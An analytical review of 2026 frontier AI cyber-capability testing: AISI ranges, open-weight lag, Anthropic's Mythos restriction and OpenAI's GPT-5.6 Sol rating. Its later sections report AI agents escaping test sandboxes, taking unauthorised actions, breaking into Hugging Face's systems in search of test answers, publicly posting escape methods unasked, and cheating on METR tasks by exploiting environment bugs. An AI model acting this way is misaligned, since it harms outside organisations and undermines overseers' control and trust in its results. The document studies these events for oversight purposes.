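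AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which a model stops reaching harder tasks. A developer could use this in a release rule that counts a failure towards ruling out an ability only if performance had levelled off before the run ended. Wei and colleagues asked for much the same evidence in 2025.

### Time horizons and a trend that kept speeding up

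AISI also uses its narrow tasks to estimate a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would take. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to the model's results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 80 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

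For all of these estimates, AISI set a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without it, the best models succeed so often that the curve never drops to 80 per cent within AISI's range of tasks, and AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit also lets AISI compare new models with old ones.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, which amounts to 5.9-fold growth a year.

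Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. With the limit in place, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. AISI could no longer tell how much longer a task would have to be before either model began to fail. It also couldn't say in May whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

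The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out a single model gave figures between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's work on software tasks, which cover a broader skill, gives a similar figure of 4.2 months over the same period. The human completion times are a weaker part of the estimate, particularly for the six longest tasks, on which AISI had timed only a few people.

A bigger problem is that the token limit, which was meant to make the comparison fair, holds newer models back more than older ones, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. In AISI's later work, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher budget, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

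The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. The longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours, so the estimate probably extends the curve beyond anything AISI had tested. Still, it is clear enough that the set-up behind AISI's best-known trend, which was already alarming, made progress look slower than it was.

Developers' test results therefore go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds some way below the real ones to allow for progress between rounds of testing. Over six months, a horizon that doubles every 8 months grows by a factor of about 1.7, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of about 2.4. A safety margin based on AISI's estimate in November 2025 would have been too small three months later. Time horizons are an imperfect guide to danger, because the tasks people find hard are not always the ones that slow a model down, so they are better for deciding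 when to test again than for setting the threshold.

### Zero Energy

AISI had warned in April that networks without defences would soon be so easy that their results would no longer distinguish between the most capable models. It spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design.

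The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separately managed parts, for corporate work, administration and research. Its protections include a dedicated computer for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack). AISI did not deliberately include a way to break in. According to the abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to find out whether a model can discover an attack path on its own.

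The models started with a computer on the edge of the network and no login details for it. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research section, and AISI gave them no other guidance.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

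An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

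Small samples are less of a problem here than with The Last Ones. Twelve solves in twelve runs give a 95 per cent interval of 76 to 100 per cent. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is also very unlikely to be luck. If Sol had made only three attempts, the chance of such a complete split between two equally able models would have been 1 in 455. The two Astra models both have perfect records, and only the time and cost of their runs suggest that the newer one is better. Time and cost could keep the range useful for a while, even though the success rate can't rise.

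The token budget again affected the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million, which is higher than in most published tests, would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists many caveats from the technical report. Several of them mean that the test was easier than a real attack:

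- AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world.
- Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team or AI system responded to what it found.
- AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well with the way it had set up the simulated computers.
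- The software had no security updates from September 2026 or later.

The router error is the most awkward problem, because breaking in from outside was supposed to be part of the challenge and the results can't show how often the models would have managed it without the error. The error alone doesn't explain the successes, though. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same shortcut, but it failed every time. The Astra models also had to do original security research after getting in. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

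Other differences could make a real company easier to attack. Zero Energy was small and new, with no staff to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a real business. Its network was entirely on its own premises, while most organisations now rely on cloud services, which could help or hinder an attacker. AISI added that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

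AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, as its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with either model. Switching off safeguards is standard in a capability test, but it creates risks for the testers. In an incident earlier in 2026 that AISI disclosed, agents with their safeguards off and internet access acted against real people and organisations during a cyber test.

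OpenAI had already rated both Astra models Critical, and AISI said its results supported that rating. The test quite closely fits the second of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical, which is that a model given only a broad goal plans and carries out a novel attack on hardened targets. But the test used only one small network, with an unintended shortcut and no one defending it. A sceptic could reasonably say that the models showed a Critical ability against unattended targets, but that the test didn't show how they would fare against an alert security team.

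The timing was less reassuring than the result, because AISI published its findings three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Constantin, AISI could test an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so at least some of the evidence existed before OpenAI launched that newer model. Two-day test runs can fit into a release schedule, but building a network that the next model can't immediately beat takes months, and at the current pace that model may arrive before the network is ready.

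### When similar abilities become downloadable

A developer can keep a dangerous model on its own servers, but others may soon publish the weights of one that is nearly as good. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long this takes by matching two open-weight models with earlier closed models that performed about as well.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
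|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the range was longer than that, since it did worse there than a model seven months older. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has many fewer ranges than narrow tasks. But ranges are closer to a real attack, so the longer lag may be more relevant. A model might stall on a range because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep to a long plan, and the step counts don't distinguish between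 the two.

The open models were cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which would partly make up for its lower reliability on tasks where failed attempts have no consequences. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

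GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking, though OpenAI had not proved that the model met its definition of High. Four months later, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which did about as well on AISI's narrow tasks, with none of OpenAI's monitoring or account checks. That result doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 meets OpenAI's definition either.

AISI argues that the delay from restricting GPT-5.3-Codex gives defenders "preparation time", in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. If defenders use the restricted model to repair widely used software in those months, the restriction prevents attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but if the model goes unused, the same attacks may come a few months later.

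A short lag also makes a late test result more harmful. If a weak test keeps a developer from noticing a dangerous ability until two months after release, and the lag is 4 to 7 months, defenders lose about 30 to 50 per cent of their time to prepare. Better elicitation could have saved that time for a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens.

Because of the lag, developers may also be tempted to relax their rules on the grounds that a similar model is already public, which OpenAI's framework allows under certain conditions. AISI's results suggest that a developer citing only the narrow tasks would overstate how much of the danger was already public. GLM-5.2 had caught up with GPT-5.3-Codex on those tasks, but on The Last Ones it only matched the older Claude Opus 4.5.

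Some developers of open-weight models seem to have built in few safeguards against misuse. The Decoder reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which AISI and its American counterpart tested together in July, helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing. It performed better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models.

AISI warns against projecting the lag of 4 to 7 months forward, which would put an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. The open models in its study had caught up only with closed models released by February 2026, before the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's results suggest that those jumps may take longer to match.

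## Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's later delays

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. By November it was holding back new models again, this time because it thought its safeguards were too weak.

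### A restriction that no rule required

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners for the restricted release, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned. The terms limited the model to cybersecurity work, but Anthropic did not automatically block any of the partners' requests. It monitored them with classifiers, programs that flag possible misuse. The classifiers tracked three kinds of use separately: uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms; risky work, such as developing exploits; and everyday work, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

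Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic assessed the model against the policy's existing thresholds and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Somebody applying the policy alone could therefore have approved a general release.

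People at Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after they saw its hacking results and judged them too dangerous. Their judgement was sensible, but Anthropic had not published what test result would end the restriction. It said only that it would next try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, and that it eventually aimed to offer models like Mythos Preview at scale.

### What the tests could still measure

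Mythos Preview saturated nearly all of Anthropic's hacking tests. The table compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then.

| Test | Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve 35 capture-the-flag puzzles | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, given a description of each | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes into working exploits | Exploited one bug, unreliably | Exploited four bugs, reliably |
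| Outside testers' corporate network | Complete an attack that would take an expert more than 10 hours | No earlier frontier model had solved it | Solved |

Cybench could not have shown any improvement, because Opus 4.6 already had a perfect score. Anthropic had also found grading errors that marked some successful answers as wrong, so earlier Claude models may have looked weaker than they were.

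Mythos Preview made a clear but moderate gain on CyberGym, and even that may be overstated. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a higher score of 74 per cent for Opus 4.6, following a note in a later model's system card. That cuts Mythos Preview's lead from 16 percentage points to 9, unless its score would also have risen with the same change. Epoch AI also suspected that CyberGym was essentially saturated.

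The most revealing test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had earlier found in Firefox and that Mozilla fixed in the next version. Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of crashes caused by those flaws and five attempts at each group, 250 in all. To earn full marks, the model had to run code of its own choosing in a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine. The copy lacked the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so a successful attempt was still far from breaking into a user's computer.

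Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs, so the 250 attempts were less varied than they sound. When Anthropic removed those bugs and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, scored higher than it had with the bugs included, so the first test alone would have underestimated it. Anthropic guessed that Sonnet 4.6 had identified the two bugs as promising, failed to exploit them, and did not try easier ones.

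Anthropic did not push hard for high scores. It ran its own hacking tests at the default effort setting and with extended reasoning switched off, though the model had a tool for thinking between steps. Unless it noted otherwise, it tested the final version with safeguards rather than a helpful-only version. The outside testers used an early version. Anthropic disclosed that, late in the process, it had discovered oversights that "had put us at risk of underestimating model capabilities".

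None of this changed the decision about Mythos Preview, because the results were alarming anyway. It would matter much more for a model with borderline results.

### Unknown flaws in real software

Anthropic's benchmarks were nearly saturated, so it relied mostly on the model's results on real software. It reported that over a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. In the accompanying post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "strikingly capable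 at computer security tasks".

This evidence avoids two weaknesses of benchmarks. The model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, and the targets were programs that people use. But a list of discoveries doesn't by itself show how much better a model is than its predecessor, which might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May that the model's ability to develop exploits was one of the main reasons for restricting it. They were most concerned that it could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those into a complete attack. They published this explanation six weeks after the decision, but the April system card already included the Firefox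 test, so it doesn't look like they invented the explanation afterward.

In the outside tests, however, Mythos Preview found no new way to escape a properly configured, fully patched sandbox, an isolated computer meant to contain it.

### Whether earlier tests gave warning

According to aiworld.eu, Anthropic had already written in the Opus 4.6 system card, before Mythos Preview, that its standard hacking test, Cybench, was saturated and "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". The warning was accurate, but it didn't indicate how soon a large jump in capability would come, and a company without a useful test can't tell how fast its next model is improving.

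The exploit results for Opus 4.6 were, if anything, reassuring. In Anthropic's earlier work with Mozilla, the model had produced working exploits in only two of several hundred attempts, or about 1 per cent or less. The next model, Mythos Preview, could produce them reliably. An early-warning threshold at, for example, a 10 per cent success rate would have given no early warning, because Opus 4.6 was far below it and Mythos Preview was already above it.

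In hindsight, the two successes deserved more attention than the hundreds of failures because they showed that the model could do the whole task, though not consistently. Anthropic could not fairly be expected to predict the jump from two successes, but those successes were a good reason to test exploit development more often.

Anthropic first became concerned during training, about the model's general ability. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a new model widely, to check that it wouldn't damage internal systems. Staff got access on 24 February. Testing revealed the leap in hacking ability.

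### The sceptical case

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe. If the two models were equally capable, Anthropic had withheld a model that was safe to release, or had at least made it sound more exceptional than it was.

Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June 2026 and assessed claims about finding flaws separately from claims about exploiting them. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

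Epoch AI gave two reasons why the critics had seen no gap. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was about as good, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. Many of the benchmarks were also close to saturation, and the gap between the two models was clear on newer tests with more room at the top, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. AISI had independently found a step up over earlier models.

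The estimate of seven months is less certain than the conclusion that there was a jump, because the benchmarks in the index allow different numbers of attempts. Most allow one, but OpenAI's capture-the-flag test allows 12, and SCONE-Bench, which tests attacks on smart contracts, allows eight. Anthropic also made SCONE-Bench, which was one of the four tests that contributed most to the measured improvement. The other three were not Anthropic's, so any bias from including SCONE-Bench can't explain the whole result.

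A lead of seven months also means that, on the old trend, someone would have built a model this good at exploits by about November 2026, so the restriction dealt with a danger that was coming soon anyway. This slightly supports the sceptics, because it makes Mythos Preview less exceptional, but it also makes giving defenders a head start more urgent.

The argument from GPT-5.5's quiet launch is weak. OpenAI had rated the model High and monitored its use, and these safeguards may have prevented disasters. The launch therefore doesn't show what would have happened without them.

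### Did Mythos Preview find flaws that older models couldn't?

The sceptics have a much better case on finding flaws, although the evidence against them looks overwhelming at first. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws rated high or critical was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in less than three weeks.

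But these organisations had also started spending far more on looking for flaws. Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of this work, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Epoch AI could not tell how many of the flaws an older model would have found with the same money, and it knew of no unsaturated public benchmark that measured how well models find them.

Some evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large codebase, so this evidence is weaker than it seems.

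Curl, a widely used networking program, provides more telling evidence. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI tools over the code before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one real flaw, of low severity, and reported four others that turned out not to be flaws. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been few flaws left for even a much better tool to find.

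Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that its advance over earlier models was unclear. Its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That can matter a great deal to a small team of maintainers who have to read every report.

Strictly speaking, the restriction can't have been a false positive, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold for the model to fall short of. The company could still have overstated the danger. It had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. The claim about exploiting flaws has held up well, but the claim about finding them remains unproven. Exploit development was a main reason for the restriction, so the decision rests on the better-supported claim.

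Anthropic's caution also had only modest drawbacks. Most customers waited nine weeks for a comparable model, and in the meantime defenders found far more flaws than usual. The strongest remaining criticism is that Anthropic might have achieved much of this by paying the same organisations to use an older, publicly available model.

### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 alongside Claude Fable 5, which was for general use and had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Their shared system card applies at least some of the Mythos 5 test results to Fable 5 "by extension", so the two appear to be the same model with different safeguards.

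The underlying ability was at least as dangerous as it had been in April. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, Mythos 5 completed 36.7 per cent of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6 per cent. Anthropic was willing to release a model of this class to the public because it now had safeguards it considered adequate.

Fable 5's safeguards have to distinguish attackers from defenders, and Epoch AI's findings suggest why that is difficult. Blocking exploit development would remove the ability in which Mythos Preview had advanced most, but it would also make the model less useful to defenders. They could still search for flaws, but Epoch AI attributed the model's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

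Anthropic responded by varying the safeguards by user. In October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals access with less blocking, into three tiers. Members of Project Glasswing moved into the tier called Specialized Access. By then, release decisions were largely about who could use a dangerous ability rather than whether to release it at all.

### Four delays in November

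Meanwhile, Anthropic was having problems with its own use of the models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents disclosed in late July. In one, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

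In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that developers also had to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law to this effect and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily.

| What Anthropic held back | Reason | Length |
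|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next generation of models | To protect the weights better and improve alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Classifiers for misuse were not good enough | Until they improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No fixed period announced |
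| Use of newly trained frontier models in research on their successors | To try out a waiting period | 14 days |

Press accounts confused some of these delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) said the six-week delay was to a model's public release. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) correctly said it was to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, and treated the paused releases separately. The six-week delay wasn't a response to a capability result, because the model didn't exist yet and couldn't have failed a test. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused it either.

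The paused releases are much closer to a gate. Anthropic had finished models and tested the classifiers meant to guard them. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei did not say in that passage what the standard was. It could be a maximum share of attacks that get through, or a minimum number of hours that the classifiers must withstand expert attackers. Without a figure, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has met the standard when it resumes releases.

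The limits on internal use were a marked change from February, when Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to staff after a 24-hour review. An early version already in internal use later escaped from a test sandbox after the tester asked it to try. It also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic said that all the severe incidents of this kind involved versions that predated some of its most effective training against such behaviour.

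### From the model's ability to the strength of its safeguards

In April, Anthropic asked whether Mythos Preview was too capable to release. By November, it more or less assumed dangerous capabilities and asked whether its safeguards could contain them. Basing the decision on safeguards gives a developer something to work on during a delay, because it can't easily remove a skill from a finished model but can improve a classifier.

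Capability tests still matter under this approach because the required strength of the safeguards depends on what the model can do. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Amodei proposed legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. If a weak test underestimates a model's capabilities, the developer will build safeguards that are too weak for it.

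The results of safeguard tests, like those of capability tests, depend on the testers' effort. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex much faster than the other red-teamers did on average, so a developer that relied on the slower team might greatly overestimate its safeguards. The most important false negative may then be a missed weakness in the safeguards rather than a missed ability in the model.

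Classifiers also protect only the copy of the model that Anthropic runs. Someone who stole the weights could use the model without them, so the six-week delay to improve security complements the pause in releases. Constantin reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a sign of serious work, but also that attackers may have had many ways in while the company was already running models that could find them.

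### How much the delays cost

Anthropic was not bound by a promise to pause when it took these steps, since it had withdrawn its unconditional promise in February. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up about half of it by delaying for six weeks. Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that a company's shares will always fall if it slows down.

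Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, but Anthropic is trying a waiting period of only 14 days. It had said just weeks earlier that AI was speeding up its research enough to cross the company's own threshold for that danger, so this would have been a natural time to try the longer period.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects. He objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can keep the risks acceptably small as models improve. He also thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice is still "woefully inadequate", so competitors who copy it will race towards more powerful AI with too little protection.

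## GPT-5.6 Sol: rated High, then involved in a real intrusion

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 with a High rating for hacking, one level below Critical. Within days, copies of it were helping a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several AI safety experts thought OpenAI had failed to recognise a Critical model. If so, this was a serious false negative, because OpenAI's rules call for a halt to development at that level.

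### The evidence for a High rating

OpenAI relied mainly on VulnLMP, a test in which the model searches for flaws in real software over several days, to rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a large computing budget and a scaffold that could pursue many leads in parallel. A separate checker decided whether a crash was a real security problem. The targets included the browsers Chromium and Firefox, according to *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. The model found flaws and some of the building blocks of exploits, and got further with one flaw than GPT-5.5 had, but it never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI thought the model searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work.

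In its account of the test, OpenAI doesn't say how many targets, runs or tokens it used. Readers therefore can't work out how high the model's success rate could be despite the failures, as they could if they knew it had failed ten out of ten attempts.

Outside testers found that the model was somewhat better than GPT-5.5.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular): unknown flaws in current products | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 |
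| FrontierCyber, hardest tier only | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular): long attacks, average success | About 25% | 28% |
| The Last Ones (AISI): attack on a corporate network | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Doing Life (AISI): runs reaching step 21 of 23 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The gaps on FrontierCyber and The Last Ones could each be due to chance, though the newer model did better in every comparison except the hardest tier. Failing all nine challenges is weak evidence that the model can't solve very hard ones. If the nine were a random sample of very hard targets, its true success rate on such targets could still be as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

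The successes on FrontierCyber are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's rating. They included zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in a widely deployed database system and a common mobile operating system, so GPT-5.6 Sol could already find such flaws before its release. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe ones. Irregular still saw limits against hardened targets. AISI judged more narrowly that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone told it to and it already had a foothold.

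OpenAI acknowledged that longer runs, further training or a different scaffold might reveal more capability. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, it reported results with two-hour and six-hour limits. It said the model had produced no full exploit "under the conditions tested", and cited the remaining uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* that OpenAI offered a preview in June only to a small, vetted group, at the US government's request.

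Before the general release, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold, in some cases by exploiting bugs in the test environment. Its time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring programming ability, but in a hacking test it can exclude evidence of hacking ability, because breaking the test environment may be harder than the task.

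### The intrusion

In July, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model got out of their test environment during OpenAI's internal hacking tests. The tests were run with the models' refusals reduced and OpenAI's usual safeguards off. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

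In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to the two models together. Its later investigation found that their roles were very different. According to OpenAI's technical report, the unreleased model, which was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out the main attack and developed many of the techniques. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced an exploit and ran code on a single server, but failed to gain wider access. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data.

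This division of work matters for the rating because, although GPT-5.6 Sol took part in a serious attack, OpenAI's account doesn't show that it could have carried out the attack without the stronger model.

### The dispute over the Critical definition

Most of the public argument took place before OpenAI published those details. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted three critics on 25 July. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it "looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria". He meant the unreleased model, so his argument doesn't imply that GPT-5.6 Sol was rated wrongly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the framework, because they had worked independently over a weekend and chained several zero-days together. Peter Wildeford, head of policy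 at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

Johnston also pointed out a weakness in his own case. A model can reach Critical by developing zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and the exploits in this attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives control of the core of an operating system. The condition also requires doing this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The agents broke into parts of two companies' infrastructure and a few outside accounts and services, which is arguably not many.

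But these phrases belong to only one of the two alternative conditions for Critical. The second covers novel attacks on hardened targets by a model given only a broad goal. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their goal was to solve their test tasks, and they devised the attack themselves. OpenAI's technical report concludes that autonomous agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is very close to the wording of the second condition.

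The framework does not say what counts as hardened, so someone could still deny that the unreleased model was Critical by arguing that Hugging Face was not hardened. OpenAI could make the same argument about any company after a model breaks in. Unlike the undefended networks in most tests, Hugging Face had a security team that noticed the attack and stopped it, but the agents had already spread through several of its systems by then.

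Another possible defence, that no single agent did all this, is weak because an attacker can also run many copies of a model, and OpenAI has promised to test models with the best scaffolds available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents on separate tasks shared their discoveries and pooled their computing power, which took them well beyond what one agent might achieve. This is a reason to distinguish one agent's ability from a group's, but the rating should include both.

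Some commentators objected to calling the agents rogue. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that they did what they were asked to do in the test, and Alan Woodward, a visiting professor quoted by Scientific American, denied that this was really "running amok". They have a point, since OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and encouraged advanced exploitation in its prompts. But the agents were not asked to attack an outside company. Some wrote in their reasoning that such an attack was probably unauthorised, and a few refused to take part.

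Newport's argument is mainly about propensity, so it has little bearing on the rating. A model that breaks into a company when told to has shown the same ability as one that does so unasked. The intrusion is also weak evidence of what customers could do with GPT-5.6 Sol, because they use it with safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test.

### Was the rating wrong?

GPT-5.6 Sol's High rating was probably right. The model contributed to the intrusion, but the main discoveries came mostly from elsewhere. It later failed every attempt at AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, which both Astra models solved. Better elicitation might have changed that result, but it's the most direct evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol performs on a hardened network without help from a stronger model.

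After the incident, OpenAI still described GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical on 7 August. It also treated the updated version it released later that month as High, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

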